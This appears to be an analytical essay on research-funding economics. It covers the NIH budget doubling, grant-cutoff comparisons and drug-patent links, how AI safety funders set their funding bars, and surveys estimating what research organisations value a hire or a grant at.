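The success rate of grant applications can stay the same even when the amount of money changes a lot. Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a rise of 76 percent after inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen studied the effect on the R01, the standard NIH grant for a scientist and her team, in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). These are their figures for new projects.

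| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average award | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |
| Winners who succeeded with their original proposal | 55% | 51% | 32% |

The money for new projects (the number of awards times their average size) roughly doubled between 1997 and 2003, from $756 million to $1.56 billion, but the success rate rose by less than one percentage point. If scientists had submitted the same number of applications and asked for the same amounts as in 1997, the 2003 money would have paid for 49 percent of them. But larger and more numerous grants attracted more applications. NIH regards about 25 percent as the right share to support, so it increased the number of awards in step with applications and made each award bigger. Judging by the success rate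 alone, money would have seemed as scarce in 2003 as before the doubling.

After 2003 the budget stopped growing, and by 2007 it had lost 11 percent of its value at the prices biomedical laboratories pay. Between 2003 and 2006 the number of awards fell by 20 percent, but the success rate fell by a third because applications kept rising, so the success rate overstated the decline in awards.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the extra applications with a small model. Each researcher wants one grant and can submit no proposal, one or two. The strongest submit one because they are almost sure to win. When the agency makes fewer awards, some of them are no longer sure and submit two. Winners of new grants had submitted 1.7 proposals on average in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The same people appeared more often in the application count, and each had less time to review other people's proposals.

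The success rate can fall even when the budget doesn't. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (Association of American Medical Colleges, 2026) reports that NIH committed its full budget in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026 but made fewer awards each year. *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (The Scientist, 2026) gives two causes. The longer-lasting one is that NIH now pays for many multi-year grants in full at the start.

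Paying for a five-year grant in advance takes money that would have started five ordinary grants, which are paid year by year. If an agency that used to start 100 grants a year puts half of its money for new grants into advance payments, it starts 50 ordinary grants and 10 prepaid ones, a fall of 40 percent. *What the NIH’s new funding model means for your lab*, in R&D World, gives the same figure. Part of the fall is temporary, because the agency owes less in later years on the grants it has prepaid.

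The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for most federally funded nonmedical research at American universities, has published data on proposals closer to the funding cutoff. It funded 76 percent of the proposals its reviewers rated highly in 1997, but only 62 percent in 2006. The highly rated proposals it declined in 2006 had asked for $2 billion. That suggests it could have spent a good deal more before it ran out of strong projects, though reviewers lose nothing by rating generously and may do so more often when they know money is short.

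### What the doubling did to young scientists

The doubling also shows what can happen to the people a field recruits while its money is growing. Freeman and Van Reenen describe the number of working scientists with the formula that economists use for machines:

scientists this year = recruits + (1 − δ) × scientists last year

where δ is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field of 10,000 loses 5 percent a year, so it needs 500 recruits a year to stay level. To reach 12,000 in five years it has to take in 900 in the first year and 980 in the last. After that it needs only 600 a year. The field is larger than ever, but newcomers' chances have fallen by more than a third.

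At NIH, most of the newcomers were postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates. Their numbers rose quickly during the doubling, while the number of laboratory heads barely changed. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent of the larger group in the 2000s to find academic research posts.

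NIH made 1,545 R01 awards to first-time winners in 1998, when the doubling began, and 1,720 in 2003, when it ended. The doubling therefore added 175 first grants a year, but by 2006 the number had fallen to 1,384, lower than in 1998. NIH then trimmed its continuing grants to pay for more new researchers, and first awards recovered to 1,663 in 2007. The average age at a first R01 rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, but Freeman and Van Reenen see this as a longer trend that the doubling did not cause.

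They had trouble finding any clear increase in scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, although they concede that the papers may have improved or that growth might otherwise have slowed. They also think a gradual increase in funding would have bought more research, since building five laboratories at once probably causes more than five times the disruption of building one.

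Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety are on course to grow about sixfold in two years, much faster than the NIH budget grew. If the commitments level off, the people now finishing fellowships could be in the same position as postdocs in 2004.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

Scientists with grants publish more than those without, but funders choose people who already look productive. To isolate the effect of the money, economists compare applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. Panel scores are too imprecise for a tiny difference to mean much, so the two groups should be almost alike except for the grant.

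Some near misses win on a second attempt, and agencies sometimes fund a proposal out of order. The comparison therefore needs a correction:

effect of a grant = difference in papers ÷ difference in the share who got a grant

If applicants just above the funding line publish 0.6 more papers on average than those just below it, and 80 percent of the first group eventually get a grant against 20 percent of the second, then a grant adds 0.6 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 1 paper.

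*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used all applications for R01 grants between 1980 and 2000. It found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years. This was an increase of 7 percent, so the comparison group must have published about 14 papers without the grant. Freeman and Van Reenen, citing an earlier version of the paper, add that the effect was small for everybody but larger for younger scientists.

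If these figures measured the whole effect, NIH would have been paying $1.7 million for a paper. Jacob and Lefgren think the effect is small because funders compete, which lets many unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere. In that case the study understates what the field gains from a grant. Suppose NIH can fund 50 of 100 scientists and private foundations can fund another 20. NIH rejects the scientist in 51st place, but she gets a foundation grant and publishes almost as much as the one in 50th. If NIH could fund one more scientist, she would take the NIH grant, freeing foundation money for the scientist in 71st place. The benefit would appear in his papers, which a comparison of the 50th and 51st scientists leaves out.

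Studies of whole research areas can measure some of these gains. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used quirks in the NIH's peer review rules that gave some areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. The areas that received more money later had more patents from drug and biotechnology companies.

What we can learn from the funding cut-off also depends on how well reviewers can rank proposals. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20 percent. Within that group, the scores predicted productivity poorly. This makes comparisons between applications just above and just below the cut-off more believable, since the two groups are probably similar. It also suggests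 that the last grant NIH funds is worth nearly as much as its average grant, at least by the study's measures. The study can't show whether applications ranked much lower are just as good.

### Drugs that rest on the lowest-ranked grants

The weakest grants a funder makes are evidence about the best ones it refuses, if projects just below the cutoff resemble those just above it. The Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by 41 percent for 2026, and Congress declined, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved* (2026). In a 2025 *Science* paper, Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat examined what would have been lost if a cut of that size had been made in the past. They used NIH's priority rankings to identify the bottom 40 percent of grants from 1980 to 2007, which they call at-risk, and looked for them in the patents on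 557 drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023.

MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that the patents on 40 drugs acknowledged direct support from an NIH grant, and that for 14 of the 40 at least one of those grants was at-risk. Many more drugs had an indirect link. For 59.4 percent of all the drugs studied, a patent cited at least one NIH-funded paper, and for 51.4 percent a patent cited at least one paper funded by an at-risk grant.

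That last figure is less striking than it sounds. If at-risk grants produced 40 percent of NIH-funded papers, a patent citing four such papers at random would cite at least one from an at-risk grant 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). Among drugs with any NIH citation, the actual share is also 87 percent (51.4 ÷ 59.4). The researchers also stress that citing a paper doesn't mean the drug depended on it. They found 65 drugs, or 11.7 percent, for which at least a quarter of the patent's citations were to at-risk research.

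The direct links are more useful for judging the marginal grant. If the bottom 40 percent of grants had been as good as the rest, we would expect roughly 16 of the 40 drugs to acknowledge one, or somewhat more because a patent can acknowledge several grants. The actual count was 14. Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, also reports no evidence that a link to at-risk grants is associated with lower quality. The numbers are small, but like Fang and colleagues' result, they suggest that many projects on either side of the funding cutoff have similar value.

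The drugs might have been developed even with a smaller NIH. Another funder might have paid for the same work, as Jacob and Lefgren's result suggests often happens, or a company might have done it. But the study may also understate the NIH's role, because it counts grants only through 2007 and ignores research that influenced a drug through other research. Azoulay and Sampat have received NIH funding, and Clancy worked for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which also funds research.

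### Near misses at a small AI safety fund

By its own account, the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, had its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average score passed a threshold. The threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and had reached 2.9 by August 2023, because donations had fallen while applications had become more numerous and better.

In August 2023, Long-Term Future Fund staff ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting from the top. They then published invented projects that resembled the real ones at each budget level.

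| Budget for six months | Threshold | Example of what the extra money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new interpretability method ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on evaluations ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to change subject after an earlier grant brought no substantial results ($85,000) |
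| $10 million | below 2.0 | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think especially important ($2,000) |

A donor can see from this list how the value of the next dollar falls as the budget grows, which almost no other funder of AI safety has shown. Linch Zhang, one of the staff, described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university who wants to do independent research, with some evidence of interest and ability but nothing exceptional, and a proposal the managers don't find compelling. He thought the median such application fell slightly below 2.5 but above 2.0. With the money it lacked in 2023, the fund would therefore have paid mostly for early-career people's time, and few of them would have had a mentor's full attention.

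The scores rank projects but do not measure value per dollar. Managers mainly tried to judge whether a grant would clear the threshold and scored obvious cases carelessly, so a rise in the threshold from 2.5 to 2.9 doesn't mean that grants had to be 16 percent better.

The fund also avoided saving money between years, while Open Philanthropy tried to make the best grants it could over decades. A drop in donations therefore raised the fund's bar at once. A funder that saves would spread the change over many years, so one funder could reject a project that the other would fund.

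In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of nine fictionalised grants at or just below its threshold. They ranged from $6,000 for weekend work on interpretability to $175,000 for three years of a PhD, and included $60,000 for six months of research on deception in language models by somebody who had published at major conferences. Together they would have cost $566,000. A donor could judge whether these grants were better than her other options without having to trust a score. One reader complained that the list did not show which projects had passed. Fictionalising the grants also hides most of what the managers knew about the applicants, and that knowledge often decides a case this close.

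The lists describe a small fund at a time when much less money was available, so they are not a reliable guide to what an extra dollar would buy in 2026.

### Asking evaluators for the next dollar's value

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to measure marginal value before it awards money. In its main 2025 round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators called recommenders each drew a marginal utility function for every application, a curve showing the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. They revised their curves after discussing them. Jaan Tallinn, who provided the money, drew his own curves for how much to defer to each recommender, and a computer program simulated many possible divisions of the money.

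A simplified example with one recommender and two organisations shows how such curves produce a bar. Let a and b be the grants in millions of dollars, and suppose the next dollar is worth 10 − 10a at the first organisation and 6 − 2b at the second. Each dollar goes wherever it is worth more, so the two values end up equal, and that shared value is the bar. With $1 million, each organisation gets half and the bar is 5. With $2 million, the first gets about $670,000, the second gets about $1.33 million, and the bar falls to 3.3. The second organisation gets most of the additional million because, although the first has the better project, the value of another dollar falls more slowly at the second.

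These curves are only as reliable as the recommenders' opinions, and recommenders disagreed a great deal. One group of three recommended about $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety nonprofit, and a group of six recommended $46,000. Part of the gap may arise because a dollar is worth less at an organisation that other recommenders have already funded. In two cases, one or more recommenders publicly dissociated themselves from a grant. The fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so its bar reflects its most enthusiastic evaluators, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is usually too high.

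The round's recommendations totaled $34.33 million, although the fund had estimated $10 million to $20 million. The announcement doesn't explain the increase, but Tallinn may have enlarged the budget because he saw enough good projects. If so, his bar for funding a project depends mostly on what else he could do with his money.

About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which organisations receive only if other donors give too. FAR.AI, for example, chose a rate of 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.9 million elsewhere to claim its full $719,000. Unclaimed matches would be a rough test of whether other donors share the recommenders' view.

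### Why a funder said no

Even a funder's full ranking doesn't show whether money is short unless outsiders know why it refused the projects at the bottom. If vᵢ is zero or negative, the grant isn't justified at any budget. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, said it would refuse projects it expected to do net harm however much it raised. If vᵢ is positive but far below the bar, the funder would still refuse the project with twice the budget. Only projects close to the bar are evidence that money is short. If the funder's staff never had time to assess an application, the funder has learned nothing about vᵢ.

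Published counts mix all of these together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the fullest recent figures in AI safety. The first round of the institute's Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5 percent. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants from 878 applications, or 30 percent, in the year to March 2023.

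| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main 2025 round | not published | 88 recommended | unknown |
| Alignment Project, first round, 2025–26 | over 800 | 60 | at most 7.5% |

The Alignment Project advertised to academics in every discipline and offered up to £1 million, so it probably drew many applicants with little background in alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). The small fund mostly heard from people already close to the field, so the comparison does not show that the Alignment Project was four times as short of money. A count of awards without a count of applications is even weaker evidence of a shortage. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that the institute's separate programme on wider risks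 to society made 20 awards of up to £200,000, but it does not give the number of applicants.

The 41 shortlisted proposals that the Alignment Project turned down are the best place to look for a shortage of money. They had already passed a first stage that tested relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team, and the institute's staff had helped the applicants improve their plans. If the project spent its whole £27 million on 60 grants, the average grant was £450,000, and funding the other 41 at that average would have cost about £18 million more. But expert reviewers and a board examined the full proposals before choosing, so some of the 41 presumably failed on merit. The published figures don't distinguish these from proposals that the board would have funded with another few million pounds.

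The budget grew from just over £15 million at the launch to £27 million when the institute announced the awards, as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. If funders join when they see strong applications, a call's budget depends partly on its applicants, and a low success rate is weaker evidence of a lasting shortage.

In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round for the summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. The rejected finalists can't simply reapply, as NIH applicants do, so it would be useful to know what they do next. If most find another funder and carry on, the refusal did the field little harm. If they drop the projects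 for lack of money, and the reviewers had thought the projects good, the field was short of money for that kind of research.

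## What people say they would trade for a hire, a grant or an hour

Some research inputs, such as a mentor's hours or an afternoon without committee meetings, have no market price. Economists can ask people what they would give up for them. The most a person would pay for an input is her willingness to pay. These answers cost little to collect and can cover inputs that wages and grant records miss, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

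### Salary for research money

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses answers of this kind to estimate how productive American professors believe they are. Hsieh and Klenow could use a firm's revenue to infer what a worker adds, but a laboratory has no revenue. The paper explains its alternative method using the example of a producer with a single input.

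Each unit of the input yields α units of output, which sell at a price p. Obtaining X units costs X^c, with c above 1, so every further unit costs more than the last. The producer stops when the next unit would cost more than the p × α it brings in. Now an outsider offers him one extra unit. It brings in p × α and doesn't change what his own units cost, so he goes on obtaining as many of those as before. The most he would pay the outsider is therefore

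willingness to pay = p × α, which gives α = willingness to pay ÷ p

The economist doesn't need to know the producer's output or what the producer pays for the input. In science, p stands for whatever the researcher gains from new knowledge, such as prestige or a better chance of promotion.

The method depends on an input's cost rising as a producer buys more of it. If a producer with diminishing returns could buy any amount at a fixed price, he would take an outsider's unit and buy one fewer himself, so he would offer exactly the market price for it, however productive he was. If we asked a small safety group what it would pay for an hour on a processor it can rent anywhere, it would probably give the rental price. We would learn more by asking about an hour with a mentor.

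For the real survey, Bertolotti and colleagues e-mailed 131,672 professors at the 158 American institutions with the largest research budgets. Only 4,388 (3.3 percent) finished it, and the analysis covers the 4,003 who had a salary and did research. The team randomly varied the rewards and reminders they offered, which changed how many people answered. They used this to check whether people who were harder to persuade to respond valued inputs differently, and found little sign of it.

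Each professor considered up to four offers from her university, all lasting five years:

- $250,000 more in guaranteed research funding, with a lower salary
- $1 million more in guaranteed research funding, with a lower salary
- no administrative duties, with a lower salary
- 20 more hours of duties a month, with a higher salary

She then named the smallest salary she would accept. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each dollar of research funding. At that rate, she would give up $20,000 a year for five years, out of a median salary of $140,000, to get $1 million in funding. The median professor would also pay $68 to avoid an hour of administration, which is more than the $56 or so an hour that someone with the median salary and working week earns.

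The median answer of ten cents for a dollar of funding reflects what the extra research would bring to the professor. Most of the value of new knowledge goes to other people, so a dollar of funding can buy more than ten cents' worth of science. Bertolotti and colleagues assume that researchers capture a tenth of the value, and note that the median answer fits this. But they took the assumption from studies of commercial innovators, whose estimated share runs from 2 to 15 percent. The price professors put on an hour is also hard to convert into research, because a professor excused from a committee may spend the time at home.

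To get from the answers to productivity, the economists assume that

output = α × funding^γ × research time^(1−γ)

where every professor has her own α and γ. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so their results can't show whether money and time are complements.

Within a broad field, the estimate of α, which is how much a professor believes she gets from given inputs, is about 52 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. Adjusting for narrower subjects and personal characteristics lowers the ratio to about 29. Among manufacturing firms, the ratio is usually between 1.5 and 5. Professors with high estimates published more, and citations in the sample are about as unevenly spread as the estimates.

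Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that a planner could raise total output by about 160 percent, without spending more, by shifting guaranteed funding and duties among professors in the same broad field. If every professor's guaranteed funding rose in proportion, total funding would have to grow by about 40 percent, or some $14 billion a year, to have the same effect. Shifting only the duties would raise output by about 1 percent, so almost all the gain comes from the money. When the planner could also change the total budget, it grew by only about 15 percent. This would suggest that who gets the money matters much more than how much there is, though they warn against taking the 15 percent too seriously.

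A grantmaker would struggle to achieve these gains. Rank, age and the other facts in the survey explain little about which professors have too much money and which too little, so she couldn't identify them from their CVs. If she asked applicants what they would give up for a grant, and they knew that their answers decided their funding, they would have a reason to exaggerate that the professors in the survey did not have.

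Bertolotti and colleagues call their figures "plausible upper bounds". The figures measure what professors believe, so an overconfident professor looks the same as a gifted one. The offers were also hypothetical. As a check, the researchers asked what each professor would pay for fast home internet, which should be unrelated to her science. The answers were related to what she would give up for funding or time, so some people seem to name high or low figures for everything, but the effect was small.

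Another caveat applies to the 160 percent. The professors said what they would pay to gain funding, but the planner would also take funding away from some of them. Losing money can hurt a laboratory more than gaining the same sum would help it, as with the mentors in the field of fixed teams, so the planner's cuts could do more damage than the professors' answers suggest.

### A larger grant or a longer one

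A funder can also offer time, by giving researchers longer to spend the same money. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, lengthened its grants from five years to seven in the hope that scientists would take more risks. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, drew on the same national survey to find out how much professors want this. They describe the value of a grant of A dollars lasting D years as

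value = b × A^g × D^(1−g)

and estimate that g is about 0.8. A grant that is 1 percent larger is then worth nearly four times as much to a professor as one that is 1 percent longer. The average professor would give up about $50,000 for another year.

A figure like that follows from the formula. With the value held constant, another year is worth (1−g)/g × A/D, which is a quarter of one year's funding. That is $50,000 on a grant of $1 million over five years, and $25,000 on the median grant at these universities, which is $300,000 over three years.

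Professors may be right to care so little about a grant's length, because longer grants barely changed what they planned to do. Myers and Tham offered each professor an imaginary grant of random size and length and asked how it would affect their work. Only tenured professors were more willing to take risks with a longer grant. Realistic changes to the grant moved the share of professors choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

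These answers don't show that researchers have plenty of time. An extra year on a grant moves a deadline without adding hours to anyone's week, and that deadline hardly constrains a professor who has a salary and expects other grants. Someone who lives on the grant, as some people funded by the Long-Term Future Fund did, would see another year without more money mainly as a pay cut.

### What leaders said a hire was worth

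The best-known figures of this kind in AI safety come from surveys of the wider effective altruism community. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good, ran two of them, mostly at a gathering of leaders in Oakland, California. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports the first, with 38 respondents, and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports the second, with 37.

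The 2018 sample included one person each from OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and four from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It also included people from animal and global health charities, and three from 80,000 Hours itself. Since 80,000 Hours kept individual answers private, outsiders can't tell which answers came from the AI safety groups.

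In 2017 the leaders thought of a typical recent hire and said how much money would have made them indifferent to that person "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for another three years. In 2018 the question was instead about the hire "having to stop working for you or anyone" for the next three years.

Further rounds took place in 2019 and 2023. In 2024 Rethink Priorities worked with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism to survey 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run or fund organisations that build the community. This survey replaced the question about three-year loss with three questions about a typical hiring round: how much compensation would make respondents indifferent to hiring their second choice instead of their first, how much would make them indifferent to leaving the post empty, and how much the whole community would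 need in place of a new member with the same lifetime potential as a typical hire.

| What the respondent prices | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: losing a recent hire for three years | median $250,000, mean $1.3 million | median $1 million, mean $8.2 million |
| 2018: losing a recent hire for three years | median $450,000, mean $1.05 million | median $3 million, mean $7.4 million |
| 2024: leaving the post empty | mean $272,222 | mean $1,450,000 |
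| 2024: second choice instead of first | mean $88,737 | mean $455,278 |
| 2024: the community gains such a person | mean $2,037,500 | mean $7,308,333 |

(The 2017 means are those that 80,000 Hours gave in 2018. Its original report has them slightly lower.)

A few very large answers pull the means up. In 2018 a tenth of respondents valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less and a tenth at $20 million or more. 80,000 Hours called the two years' answers very similar, although the median for a senior hire had tripled. With about 25 answers spread so widely, a median can triple by chance, so it is defensible to read the answers either as similar or as having risen. In 2024 the answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and several said they had felt rushed.

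Another question from 2017 gave a much less extreme result. The median leader thought that doubling the organisation's funding would let it do 28 percent more good, and that doubling its pool of applicants would let it do 40 percent more. If applicants and money were inputs to a Cobb-Douglas function, those answers would imply exponents of about 0.49 for applicants and 0.36 for money. So the leaders thought a lack of people held them back moderately more than a lack of money.

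The closest figure for AI safety is from 2018, when eighteen people said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median answer was $2.5 million. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, the answer depends on what a respondent thinks the money would otherwise have done. Some may have been thinking of a grant made that year, and others of a global health grant thirty years later.

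In 2018 the median leader surveyed was indifferent between one good hire now and two in two years' time, which implies a discount rate of 41 percent a year (√2 − 1). The median rate for donations was 16 percent. Some respondents told 80,000 Hours that they put little value on the second person because they did not need two people with the same skills, so part of the 41 percent is an artefact of the question.

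### Sincere answers that overstate

Suppose every leader answered honestly. The figure each one gave is still a ratio:

compensation = value of the hire ÷ value of a dollar to the organisation

If a hire is worth 30 units of output and another $1 million would add 100 units, the organisation's leader should ask for $300,000 to give up the hire. If the organisation already has nearly all the money it can use, and another $1 million would add only 10 units, she should ask for $3 million. The larger figure may therefore mean that the organisation raises money easily, not that the employee is exceptional.

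In May 2019, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* listed this among four explanations. In principle, a leader whose organisation has no use for another dollar should count the good that dollar could do if she gave it away, but 80,000 Hours doubted that everybody had considered this. By 2024, at least, organisations did have uses for more money. Rethink Priorities asked organisations at the forum how much they could spend in a year before an extra dollar did half as much good as it did then, and the answers totalled $86.25 million, an average of $7.8 million each.

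Easy money affects only the bottom of the ratio. The top is also too high for anyone considering a new applicant, because the leaders priced someone they had already found, trained and come to trust. Take an employee who adds $450,000 over three years, after her pay and her manager's time. Looking for another like her uses $200,000 worth of senior staff time and succeeds six times in ten (all these figures are invented). The new search is worth

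0.6 × $450,000 − $200,000 = $70,000

If each of the four failures ends in a bad hire that costs $175,000 to fix, the search is worth nothing. The leader can truthfully say she would need $450,000 to give up her current employee and still decide not to look for another.

Subtracting the cost of the manager's time also increases the relative differences between candidates. In an example from 80,000 Hours, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. The first therefore adds $50,000, the second $10,000 and the third nothing. The first produces 36 percent more than the second but is worth five times as much to the employer.

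80,000 Hours also thought it quite likely that the estimates were wrong. Most respondents had thought about the question for a couple of minutes. A vacancy is easier to picture than everything the organisation would do with $1 million and a manager's spare time. Leaders may also like to think highly of the people they chose. Other errors could make the estimates too low, since leaders may avoid naming a huge figure that could put off donors, or forget that a junior hire could be managing others in five years.

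80,000 Hours used the charity evaluator GiveWell to show that large figures are not absurd. GiveWell then had about 25 employees and directed about $100 million a year to the charities it recommended. That averages $4 million per employee, but a twenty-sixth employee might add far less. 80,000 Hours rests its argument on a more careful estimate, that an employee who made the recommendations 3 percent better would add $9 million over three years. It is disputed whether a typical new analyst would improve them that much.

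The 2024 questions avoid some of these problems. They cover a hiring round and compare the first choice with the second, which accounts for an employer's ability to replace one applicant with another. By that measure, the second choice is worth about two-thirds as much as the first, for both junior and senior posts. A junior applicant who takes a job that would otherwise have gone to the runner-up adds about $89,000 on average, rather than $272,000.

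Rethink Priorities noted that the median value of a second-choice junior hire, $95,000, might barely cover the cost of employing her. The wording of the question leaves unclear whether respondents had already subtracted the salary that an empty post saves. If they hadn't, employers are often right to leave a post empty when their first choice declines, as Coefficient Giving often does. If they had, the second choice is worth $95,000 more than she costs, and leaving the post empty wastes that value.

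### Why they did not hire faster

After the 2018 survey, readers asked why organisations that valued a junior employee at several hundred thousand dollars hired so few people and turned away candidates who seemed qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in a forum post, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (80000_Hours, 2018). It estimated that the organisations had hired 30 to 50 people in the previous year, more than critics might think, and gave several reasons why the number wasn't higher.

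Most of the organisations had fewer than 30 staff, and a small team can absorb newcomers only slowly. Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups, had advised 80,000 Hours itself to hire slowly. An organisation that limits its growth has, in effect, a few hiring slots a year, so it gains a lot from filling one with a better person but nothing from another good applicant once the slots are full. One bad hire can also demoralise a team. Some employers hold unusual moral views and turn down people who look suitable on paper but might not share them.

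In the 2017 survey, one leader guessed that raising salaries by 50 percent would win over only one more candidate in ten, a supply elasticity of about 0.2.

Several commenters accepted all this and concluded that "talent constrained" was the wrong description. One wrote that the organisations lacked the capacity to use the talent on offer. Another wrote that organisations would take almost anybody who could run a research group or an operations team with little supervision, but could manage only so many juniors, however good. Teichman's interviewees told him much the same about AI safety in 2025.

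In an exchange about managers' time, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff imagined an organisation that spends $1 million a year and does $10 million worth of good. Another hire would add $1 million worth of good, only 10 percent more, and the managers might have something better to do than hire. The organisation could therefore value its hires highly and still make few of them.

A critic replied that in this case the hire is not worth $1 million. If the managers could have added $950,000 in the time she takes up, she adds $50,000 and gives up whatever she would have earned and donated elsewhere. If organisations divide their managers' time sensibly, one more hire should be worth about zero.

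The staff member objected that subtracting every alternative makes all actions except the best look worthless, so it is clearer to rank them. The critic answered that only one alternative had been subtracted, the one applicants were least able to estimate.

The critic has the stronger argument. The gross figure of $1 million leaves out the manager's time, so an applicant can't use it to decide whether to join. The argument is weaker for someone competing for a post the employer has already decided to fill, because most of the manager's time will go to whoever gets the job, and the applicant adds the difference between herself and the runner-up.

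The two sides also disagreed about how much of the cost of hiring comes before the job offer. The 80,000 Hours writer who had worded the survey question guessed about half. The critic, who had recruited for an organisation outside the community, thought that selecting someone cost far less than training them and learning to trust them afterwards.

The writer conceded that the framing was probably a mistake. He had asked about past hires because leaders know how those turned out, and he worried that they couldn't predict how the next hire would do or remember what they had expected of the last one. 80,000 Hours added a note to both surveys in April 2019 saying that it now found naming the specific skills a problem needs more useful than talking about talent constraints in general.

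It also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers to either conjure up an applicant or give $X to any organisations the leader names. The applicant would be as much better than the next best as the last hire seemed to be when she applied. This question puts a dollar value on a new applicant instead of a proven employee, allows for the runner-up, and lets the money go where it does most good. No question in the 2024 round did both of the last two. The question about first and second choices allowed for the runner-up but still had the organisation receiving the money, while the one about a new community member gave the money to a major funder but left out the runner-up.

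In a 2019 comment on the forum, Jon Behar proposed dropping such questions and instead asking leaders how hard their posts were to fill, how their pay compared with the market, and whether they planned to offer new hires more. Leaders would know the answers, but these would show what employers do rather than what another researcher is worth.

A funder could ask the same question but make the answers binding. Bertolotti and colleagues point to a method for this that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. Suppose a funder has ten blocks of an experienced mentor's time to give away. Each group states the largest cut in its grant that it would accept for a block, and the funder then draws a price at random. Groups that named at least that price get a block and pay the price drawn, and the rest keep their full grants. A group that overstates its figure risks paying more than the block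 is worth to it, and one that understates it risks missing a block at a price it would have accepted, so each group does best by stating its true figure. Bertolotti and colleagues did not try this because the sums in their survey ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A block of a mentor's time would cost much less, and a funder that already pays for both mentors and grants could run the draw within its ordinary budget.

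## Where the economic framework fits a research field badly

A funder who handed out a mentor's time by that kind of draw would learn how much each group wants it, but not whether the group's research is worth doing or whether mentors will be what the field needs most in ten years. Larger samples and better questions can't fill these gaps, because wages, vacancies, budgets and surveys all rely on the same simplified picture of a field.

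### Output without a unit

Estimating marginal products requires a measure of output, and people in AI safety have not agreed on one. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, NunoSempere (2022) had six researchers each spend an hour or two comparing the value of 15 very different research documents. Their estimates varied widely, and the same person's answers also varied when similar comparisons were put in different ways. A commenter noted that one participant's values spanned about five powers of ten and another's more than twelve. The exercise shows how unreliable quick judgements are, but it was too small and brief to show how much experts would disagree after careful thought.

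A comparison between inputs may not need a unit, though. Suppose the true value of a field's research is g(Y), where Y is output as the CES formula counts it and g is any function that rises with Y. Then

value of one more mentor = g′(Y) × mentor's marginal product

value of one more junior = g′(Y) × junior's marginal product

The unknown g′(Y) cancels when we divide one input's shadow price by another's. In the static example with σ at 0.5, a mentor is worth 16 juniors whether doubling the research doubles its value or barely raises it. Only a donor who compares AI safety with something else, such as malaria nets, needs to know g.

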